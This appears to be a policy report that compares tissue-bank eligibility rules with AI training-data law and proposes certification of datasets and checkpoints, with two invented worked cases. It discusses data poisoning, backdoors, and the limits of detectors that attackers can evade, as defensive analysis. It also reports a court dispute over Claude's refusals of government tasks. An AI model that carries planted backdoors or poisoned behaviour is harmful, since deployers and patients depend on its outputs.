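Hashes, lineage tests and saved checkpoints are useful only if someone is required to keep and check them. US tissue law puts the equivalent duty on the businesses that recover, test and process tissue, and mostly exempts hospitals. AI law instead puts its duties on the company that builds or releases a model, and few of them apply to the firm that sold it the data.

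### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest binding law on training data. It covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. It binds the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must document the origin of its training data, check the data for gaps and biases, and make sure they are relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning and tampered pre-trained components. The provider must describe the data's provenance in a technical file and keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale.

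Article 25 regulates suppliers indirectly, by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies components, tools or services for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. The article doesn't mention datasets or list what a data seller must disclose. It also exempts components that anyone can get under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models, so a free dataset such as LAION-5B would probably need no agreement.

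Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, whether or not anyone uses them for high-risk work. The developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

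The European Commission published the template for this summary in July 2025. Developers must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that trained on synthetic data must name the model that generated it if that model is on the market, which would help a certifier screen for subliminal learning. But a general description is often enough for data bought privately. The public therefore learns least about individual suppliers, who are the nearest equivalent to a tissue bank's donors.

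Companies that fine-tune someone else's model often have no duty under Article 53. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become providers only if their own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Cursor's heavily retrained Composer 2 would be well over that threshold, while a typical LoRA fine-tune would be far below it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. These are the dates now in force:

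| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including the training-data summary | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

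Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the high-risk dates. *Article 113, EU AI Act* sets the original deadlines for general-purpose models, and the amendments did not change them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the high-risk rules were delayed partly to let companies see the technical standards first. Because of the delay, Articles 10 and 25 don't bind anyone yet. Systems in the listed high-risk uses that reach the market before December 2027 will stay outside the rules unless someone substantially modifies them or they are intended for public authorities.

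For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. Biometric systems sometimes need assessment by an outside body, as do many products that already needed it under other safety laws. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can inspect remotely or on site, but Orrick describes those powers mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems within very large platforms and search engines. Inspectors would rarely examine a broker that sells contractor-written examples.

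### California's disclosure laws

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their rough size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. A company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer if it materially changes the model's performance. Unlike the EU rule, the law has no computing threshold for fine-tuning.

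AB 2013 has two weaknesses as a basis for certification. A developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data, but not which model generated that data. The statute also has no enforcement section and assigns no agency to compare developers' summaries with their training data. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets.

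SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk and applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and explaining how they use outside assessors, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, the same period a tissue bank has to report a serious infection. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require anyone to record where training data came from.

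A less noticed California law comes closer to registering suppliers. It requires data brokers, which sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with, to register with the state every year. Since 2026, they have also had to disclose whether they sold or shared such data with a developer of generative AI in the past year. A firm that sells novels, computer code or model weights doesn't have to register.

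### Guidance and voluntary standards

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It is the official document closest to the idea of a dataset certificate. The agencies tell organisations to track provenance, check hashes and use digital signatures. They also advise buyers to consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free of known compromised data.

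The advice is not binding, and the word "known" limits the supplier's promise, since a supplier could honestly make it about poisoned data if no one had found the poisoning. The agencies also don't provide an inspector, so a supplier could certify its own goods.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more detailed advice, including a 2024 supplement on secure development of generative AI, which recommends that developers confirm the integrity of data before training on them. All of this advice is voluntary unless a contract makes it binding. Backdoor testing has no certified laboratories, but NIST accredits testing laboratories in other fields, such as cryptography, and that programme could be the starting point for creating them.

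Private certification bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Its controls include recording the provenance of data and vetting suppliers. A certificate usually lasts three years, and the auditors return every year. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets out the skills and procedures the auditors need.

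An ISO certificate is about as close to AATB accreditation as AI gets. Unlike a tissue bank, though, a company can choose which of its activities are covered. It may also leave out a control if it gives a reason. The certificate is for the management system, so a company could hold one because it has a sound procedure for recording provenance and still sell a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents.

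### Rules on a model's country of origin

US procurement rules screen AI more crudely, by the supplier's national ties. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to exclude AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors also face limits on using such models in Pentagon work. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office favours American-made AI for civilian agencies but does not ban foreign AI.

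These rules bind the buyer and its contractors. They are easy to apply when the seller is openly Chinese, but much harder when an American company sells a fine-tune, because the seller may not name the base model. A law about AI "developed by" a listed company also may not cover models that others build from that AI. Without routine lineage tests, enforcing the ban depends on the seller truthfully disclosing the base model.

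In September 2025 NIST's AI testing centre tested agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model and reported that they were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the US models it tested. Someone could in principle fix that fault and a retest would show the fix, but the ban would still apply. The FDA's draft guidance on tuberculosis is milder than the ban, since a donor's birth in a high-risk country only prompts further review.

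### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Procurement law also lets an agency exclude one named supplier. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, after a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Courts have disagreed about the designation.

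| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on Claude to work when needed. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for this argument. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had added to the Pentagon's doubt. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract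 term, not for its views on regulation.

The statute covers sabotage, but it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read this as not requiring a bad motive, saying that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was aiming at deceptive, subversive acts and that the majority's reading would cover a contractor that openly enforces its contract. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements supported a different reading.

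Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Anthropic also said it has no control over its models once the military has them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted much of this, stating that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a deployed model and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. One refusal the government cited involved the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

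The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that it distrusted the supplier, and in particular feared that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. The judge answered that many defence suppliers could secretly tamper with an update, and that insisting on a contract term doesn't make a company a likely saboteur. She found the designation unlawful, partly because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

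The exclusion's limits also suggest that it targeted the supplier rather than the model. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. It would be strange to allow this if the Pentagon had found a defect in Claude's weights.

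The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government says the California ruling doesn't affect it because the two designations are separate actions under different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the request appears to have followed. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

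Whichever reading of the statutes prevails, the case is a warning for certifiers. The worry about poisoned updates is technically sound, since tests can miss a well-made backdoor, but it applies to every supplier of closed models. The worry about refusals concerns the product's behavior, which a buyer can test, and the buyer can also choose another product. Neither worry is evidence that this supplier contaminated anything.

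A certifier can still be right to judge a supplier, as the FDA was when it shut down Biomedical Tissue Services over falsified donor records. But a certifier should do so only with evidence of that kind, and should report its findings about the supplier separately from those about the dataset or checkpoint.

The person who assesses a supplier's risk should also have no stake in the deal. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, the assessment came from the official who was negotiating the company's contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

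### What the rules leave out

Together, the existing rules include some of the tissue system's requirements, but they mostly apply them to the finished AI system rather than to what went into it.

| Part of the tissue system | Closest AI rule | Who must comply | Who checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | California's data-broker register, EU database of high-risk systems | Sellers of personal data, system providers | State and EU regulators | Most sellers of data and weights |
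| Donor eligibility | AI Act, Article 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | Usually the provider itself | No list of contaminants, and no signed decision on each dataset |
| Handling | *AI Data Security*, ISO/IEC 42001 | Volunteers | Nobody for the first, certification bodies for the second | No duty to validate a filter |
| Tracking | AI Act, Articles 25 and 53 | Providers, and some of their suppliers | Regulators, on request | No hash or code that must follow a dataset into a model |
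| Incident reports | SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State officials | Contamination found in a dataset |
| Inspection | AI Act | Providers | AI Office and national authorities | Routine visits to data suppliers |
| Recall | AI Act, FTC orders | Providers, and companies under an order | EU authorities and the FTC | Copies and derivatives of open weights |

The tracking gap is probably the easiest to close. Even before anyone agrees on which tests work, a law could require every seller to attach a hash and every developer to record it. The eligibility gap is harder to close because somebody has to decide what makes a dataset unacceptable.

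### Who could accredit suppliers

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote a new profession of AI auditors. AVERI aims to shape audits rather than perform them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts with secure access to non-public information verify the largest developers' safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

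A certifier would need that top level to guard against a supplier like Biomedical Tissue Services, but it is the furthest from current practice. The proposal is also meant for a handful of very large companies. Auditors could ask these companies how they vet data suppliers, but would not necessarily visit the suppliers.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies, which later drafts call independent verification organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Each body would submit a plan for judging risk and staying independent of the industry, and the state could withdraw its approval. The original version gave developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to pick the most lenient certifier.

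The certification bodies that already audit against ISO/IEC 42001 could start certifying datasets soonest. They would need different rules, because ISO/IEC 42006 is for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, is closer to what a dataset certificate requires. Another option is a trade association modeled on AATB, which could draw on its members' knowledge and change its rules quickly.

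| | Auditors on AVERI's model | Verification organisations under SB 813 | Accredited certification bodies | Trade association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside experts, with safeguards against conflicts of interest | State approval, but developers choose among them | An accreditor checks them, but clients choose and pay them | Weak, because it also represents those it judges |
| Access | Deep, including confidential records | Depends on each body's approved plan | Records, staff and sites within the agreed scope | Whatever membership requires |
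| Cost | Probably highest | Unknown | Moderate, with existing staff and procedures | Members share it through fees |
| Liability | Not settled | Certified developers could gain a legal defence | Contract and negligence law | Likely to disclaim any guarantee |
| Small and open-source suppliers | Mostly outside its scope | Free to stay out, but without the defence | May struggle with the fees | Established members could write rules that newcomers can't meet |

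Accredited certification bodies look like the best starting point for certifying datasets. They have a second layer of oversight that AATB lacks, and the general ISO rules bar them from advising clients on the management systems they audit. AVERI's deeper access would suit the few suppliers whose checkpoints thousands of others build on. None of these options has solved the problem that suppliers choose and pay their own assessors.

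A field experiment in India suggests how to make third-party audits more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories cut their pollution.

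Rechecking would be less effective for AI because finding a backdoor is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. But an accreditor could plant known poisoned examples in a sample of the datasets it sends to certifiers and see which certifiers find them. Random assignment and pooled fees would work much as they did in Gujarat.

### The case against certification

Critics of a certification scheme have good evidence for several objections. The most predictable problem is compliance only on paper. Erfan and colleagues found that the descriptions in bills of materials for Hugging Face models were mostly meaningless, but a certifier that only counted completed fields would have passed them. Auditors also tend to examine procedures because they are easier to check than billions of words.

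This went badly wrong with the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. PIP hid the silicone when auditors visited. The scandal broke in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

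A dataset certifier should therefore take its own sample of the data, and the law should state in advance what the certifier is liable for. Unlimited liability would drive certifiers away, since nobody can rule out every backdoor. A certifier could reasonably be held liable for checks it claimed to have done but hadn't.

Voluntary certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had more to gain from it. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. A lax dataset certificate could therefore be worse than none, especially if it led deployers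 to stop doing their own tests.

Cost would fall hardest on small suppliers. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for the AI Act. That would be a minor expense for a large developer, but it could be more than a small data supplier earns in a year. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments extend simpler paperwork and lower penalty caps to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover. They don't reduce the cost of properly testing a checkpoint, which is the same for small and large suppliers.

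Requiring certification for every open model would be impractical. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, so even a $5,000 certificate for each would cost about $1 million a day, mostly for models that hardly anyone will use. The volunteers who publish them would stop or ignore the rule. Large companies might welcome a requirement that removed their free competitors, which is one way an industry can capture its regulator.

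It makes sense to certify only files that someone wants to use where failure would be serious. The deployer would request the certificate and could pay for it, and others using the same file could rely on the certificate after checking that the hash matches. If 100 deployers split the cost of a $20,000 certificate, each would pay $200. Some would wait for others to pay, so hosting sites or governments might have to fund certificates for the most widely used open checkpoints.

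## What would an eligibility file for one dataset and one checkpoint contain?

An eligibility file would record what a certifier knew about a dataset or checkpoint when deciding whether to release it. The two cases in this section are invented, including the companies, people and test results, but the rules, published forms and detectors' known limits are real.

In case A, a broker offers 2 million licensed customer-service dialogues, some of which came from a model the broker can't name. In case B, a developer offers a hospital a fine-tuned model for its triage desk, but nobody has the records of one training stage.

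### Interviewing the supplier

Tissue banks already have a questionnaire that a certifier could adapt. AATB's *Uniform Donor Risk Assessment Interview* (2024) has 50 numbered questions on 16 pages. The interviewer reads them aloud to someone who knew the donor. Most are yes-or-no questions, and a yes usually leads to follow-ups about what happened and when. The interviewer records how the person knew the donor, then signs and dates the form.

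| The donor interview asks | The supplier interview could ask |
|---|---|
| Did anyone ever refuse the donor as a blood donor? | Has any buyer, certifier or hosting site refused or removed this file? |
| Was the donor ever exposed to live animal cells or tissue in a medical procedure? | Did another model write any of the data? Which one, and what was its base model? |
| Did the donor ever live or travel abroad? Where, and for how long? | Who outside the company could change the data or weights, and when? |
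| Do you have any concerns that the donation should not proceed? | The same question, put to someone who worked on the file |
| Could anyone else provide more information? | The same question, covering former staff and contractors |

The interviewer asks the last question on the donor form only if the bank's HIV test isn't labelled to detect group O, an uncommon form of the virus. A certifier could similarly ask extra questions about any hazard its tests can't detect.

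AATB has separate forms for donors over 12, younger children and birth mothers. A certifier would need one form for datasets and another for checkpoints.

Published AI questionnaires are longer and mostly cover the supplier's general practices. The closest to an eligibility file is the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations. Its 101 questions for hospitals cover topics such as where the training data came from, how the supplier prevents poisoning and which outside models it uses. The question on synthetic data is about how the supplier generated the data, but it doesn't expressly mention which model wrote it. The broker in case A could therefore answer it fully and still leave out the most important fact, which is the model's identity.

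The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a questionnaire with 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A supplier can assess itself or go on to a third-party audit. One control the questionnaire checks for is "Implement model integrity checks" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2*). P-SSCRM's *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data* has three questions, one of them about how a company tracks the provenance of its models and data. These questions help vet a company, but a certifier also needs the provenance of the particular file.

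### Case A: customer-service dialogues

An online retailer wants to fine-tune an open model with LoRA to draft replies to customers. Staff will check each draft before sending it.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Broker D-417. Legal name, one office, a named contact and a signed statement that the entry is accurate |
| Alteration | Small for 1.4 million dialogues, where the broker replaced names and order numbers with placeholders. The broker then mixed in 600,000 model-written dialogues |
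| Match with original use | Good. Both uses are customer service |
| History interview | The broker's data engineer says that 14 companies supplied the 1.4 million. A subcontractor supplied the other 600,000 and won't name its model. The engineer knows of no earlier refusal |
| Records obtained | All 14 licences, and the companies' help-desk logs for 300 dialogues |
| Records missing | The name and base of the model that wrote the 600,000 |
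| Tests | A search for personal details found none. Reviewers found bad advice in six of 300 dialogues. A perplexity filter found nothing unusual, but such filters have missed nearly all the poison in published tests |
| Decision | Release the 1.4 million with restrictions and keep the 600,000 in quarantine. Helen Marsh, data reviewer, 12 November 2026 |
| Identification code | DS-417-2, with the SHA-256 hash of the released file and of the original it came from |
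| Events that reopen the decision | The subcontractor names its model, a source company reports a break-in, a deployer reports strange output, the retailer changes the use, or a year passes |

Marsh can release part of the dataset because the broker tagged the model-written dialogues. The tags could be wrong, so she picks 300 untagged dialogues at random and checks them against the original companies' logs. According to the logs, staff typed the replies in all 300. If 1% of the untagged dialogues were model-written, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The share of untagged dialogues that are model-written is therefore probably below 1%, or fewer than 14,000 dialogues.

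She holds back the 600,000 because the unnamed model might share a base with the one the retailer is fine-tuning, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. She could have released them for training that updates all the weights, since Nief and colleagues found that the effect then disappeared. But releasing them would have relied heavily on one study, and the retailer plans to use LoRA anyway.

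The bad advice is less worrying because it appears in 2% of the sample, whereas a 25% share of wrong health answers produced mild misalignment in OpenAI's experiments.

Marsh can't rule out poisoning. If the 1.4 million dialogues included 250 poisoned ones, her sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing any. Anyone can write to a help desk, so an outsider could have planted text in the customers' messages. It would be harder to control what the staff wrote back. She therefore requires the retailer to train the model to produce only the staff replies, and the label reads:

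> DS-417-2 contains 1.4 million customer-service dialogues. POISONING HAS NOT BEEN RULED OUT. Up to about 1% of the data may be model-written. Only the staff replies may be used for training. Models trained on them may be used only for drafts that a person checks, not for agents that can issue refunds or run commands. Rights were assessed separately, and commercial training is allowed until 31 December 2028.

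The broker plans to deliver more dialogues every month. Under the eCFR, a bank that has fully screened a living donor within the past six months can use a shorter procedure for a repeat donation, recording only what has changed. Marsh could use a similar procedure for later deliveries from the 14 companies, but any new source would need a full interview.

A certifier would also reopen the file when a new hazard is discovered, but would not necessarily have to repeat the whole interview. During the Zika outbreak, an addendum to the *Uniform Donor Risk Assessment Interview* (2016) added questions about joint pain, red eyes and recent travel. A certifier could similarly send suppliers a short list of questions about the new hazard.

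### Case B: a model for the triage desk

The hospital wants a model to sort patients' written messages into emergency, same-day and routine. Nurses would read the emergencies at once, but a routine message could wait two days. The Health Sector Coordinating Council rates AI-driven triage as high impact, the second highest of its four levels.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Developer M-052. Legal name, two offices, a named contact and a signed statement |
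| Alteration | Large. Three rounds of fine-tuning changed how an open model with 8 billion parameters answers medical questions |
| Match with original use | Poor. The base model's documentation describes a general assistant and advises against medical decisions |
| History interview | The developer's lead engineer says stage 1 used medical textbooks and stage 3 used 40,000 triage messages. A consultancy carried out stage 2, "safety tuning", and has since closed. Another hospital had refused the model because of this gap |
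| Records obtained | Data, scripts and checkpoints for stages 1 and 3 |
| Records missing | The data and training script for stage 2 |
| Tests | Five, listed below |
| Decision | Refused. Paul Okafor, model reviewer, 20 November 2026 |
| Label | NOT FOR PATIENT CARE. Stage 2 history missing. No defect found |
| Identification code | CP-052-1, with the SHA-256 hash of the file list |
| Events that reopen the decision | Someone finds the stage 2 records, or the developer submits a version trained without that stage |

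The model fails on both alteration and use, so it goes into a stricter tier and would need a clinical trial as well as an eligibility decision. The hospital would also have to find out whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

The engineer gives Okafor the name of a former employee of the consultancy, who remembers about 30,000 example conversations, some written by freelancers and some taken from a public website, but has no copy of them. Like a relative's memory of a donor, her account can reveal a risk, in this case text that strangers could edit, but it can't show that the data were clean.

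| Test | Result | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Clean | Scanners have missed real cases |
| Lineage test | Confirms the named base model | Doesn't show what data the developer or consultancy added |
| Trigger scan | No alarm | Microsoft's scanner has no measure for a wrongly sorted emergency |
| Comparison of weights with the base | No suspicious token | An attacker who knows the method can evade it |
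| Triage trial | Missed four of 1,000 emergencies | Would not reveal a backdoor unless a message contained the trigger |

Okafor refuses the model even though no test found a defect. Suppose there was a 1% chance that stage 2 planted something harmful, and the tests together would catch half of such cases and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. A clean result would then lower the chance only to about 0.5%. All three inputs are guesses, but with tests this weak, a clean result can't replace the missing history. Tissue banks likewise don't accept a negative test on heavily diluted blood as enough to clear a donor.

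The refusal is also easier to justify because the developer can probably fix the problem cheaply. It still has the checkpoint from the end of stage 1 and could repeat stage 3 from there. If each of the 40,000 messages has 500 tokens and the developer goes through them three times, that makes 60 million tokens. A common rule of thumb for training is

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or two hours on one AI chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The speed, message length and number of passes are assumptions. The new version might also lack whatever caution stage 2 added, so the developer might have to repeat the safety tuning with recorded data.

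In the meantime, the hospital could try the refused model on old messages, where it can't affect anyone's care. Similarly, the eCFR lets tissue banks release tissue from an ineligible donor for nonclinical purposes if they label it "For Nonclinical Use Only".

### An exception for urgent need

When a patient has an urgent medical need, a tissue bank may release tissue with failed or unfinished checks without first getting the FDA's permission. An AI version of this exception would need more safeguards, because the supplier and the deployer may both gain from calling a need urgent.

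| Condition for an AI exception | How someone could abuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable option exists | The deployer doesn't look for one | Count other certified models and human staff as options |
| Serious harm is likely without the model | A commercial deadline becomes an "emergency" | Require figures, such as how many emergencies are waiting unread |
| Someone responsible for those at risk makes the request | The supplier writes the request | The hospital's medical director signs, and the certifier decides within two working days |
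| The label lists the missing checks | Staff never see the label | Show the warning on the screen where staff use the model |
| The exception ends | The deployer keeps renewing it | Allow 14 days and one renewal |

Suppose the hospital in case B requests an exception in January because flu has tripled the number of messages. Okafor refuses because the hospital managed last winter by hiring temporary nurses and could do so again. He might agree if a cyberattack had disabled the phones and no extra nurses were available, provided a nurse still read every message within an hour.

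Case B also shows a limit of the rule that lets a bank release tissue before finishing its checks. Nobody can complete the history of stage 2, so an exception under that rule would stay open forever. Okafor should treat the model as refused, and any exception should carry the stronger warning used for tissue from an ineligible donor.

An exception would also expose more people. A graft goes to one patient, but a model that sorts 300 messages a day would handle 4,200 in 14 days, so the time limit matters more than it does for tissue.

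Exceptions for tissue seem to be rare. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2020), FDA assumed for planning purposes that 30% of establishments would document one urgent need a year. That is 821 cases among about 2.6 million distributed products, or one in 3,200, though the real number could be quite different. An AI certifier should publish its actual count of exceptions for each supplier, because a supplier that often relies on them may be avoiding the normal checks.

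### Staff time and computing

The same FDA notice estimates how long tissue banks spend on records. It allows five hours per donor for the eligibility decision (including the documented interview), another hour to record the results, and half an hour for the papers that go with each product. The table applies these figures to the two cases, counting each source company in case A and each training stage in case B as one donor.

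| Task | Case A, hours | Case B, hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and eligibility decision | 70 | 15 | FDA, 5 hours per donor |
| Recording the results | 14 | 3 | FDA, 1 hour per donor |
| Label and summary | 0.5 | 0.5 | FDA, 30 minutes per product |
| Chasing missing records | 8 | 20 | Assumption |
| Reading 300 dialogues and matching them to logs | 65 | – | Assumption, 13 minutes each |
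| Running and reviewing technical tests | 16 | 60 | Assumption |
| Checking 1,000 triage answers | – | 67 | Assumption, two nurses at 2 minutes each |
| Total | About 175 | About 165 | |

At an assumed $100 an hour, each file would cost about $17,000. The 60 hours for testing the checkpoint is the least certain figure, because the certifier would have to build its own measure of wrongly sorted emergencies, which could take much longer the first time. An urgent-need request would add at least the two hours that the FDA allows for documenting one.

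This approach works for 14 companies but not for a web scrape. At six hours per source, covering a crawl of a million websites would take 6 million hours, about two and a half times what the FDA's notice allows for a year of recordkeeping across the whole tissue industry. A certifier would have to assess a scrape as a whole and accept a much weaker history.

A new certifier would also have to write its procedures. The FDA estimates that this takes a new tissue establishment 48 hours and that updates take an existing one 24 hours a year, and it kept both figures in its 2023 notice. An AI certifier would probably need far more time, because tissue banks can start from published standards and decades of practice.

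Computing for both files would cost less than $50, assuming a rate of $3 an hour. Measuring perplexity on case A's 1.4 million dialogues with a 1-billion-parameter model would take under an hour on one chip, if each dialogue has 400 tokens. The trigger scan in case B might take ten hours. Scanning a trillion-parameter model could take more than 100 times as long, but would still cost less than the staff time.

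Some work continues after release. The FDA expects blood and tissue establishments to spend 43,246 hours a year on 17,818 deviation reports, or about 2.4 hours per report, according to AABB's *FDA Seeks Comment on BPD, HCT/P Deviation Reporting* (2026). The total is up by nearly half since fiscal 2024, mainly because blood and plasma establishments filed more reports after the FDA revised its guidance for them. A certifier's workload after release would likewise depend on how much it required suppliers and deployers to report.
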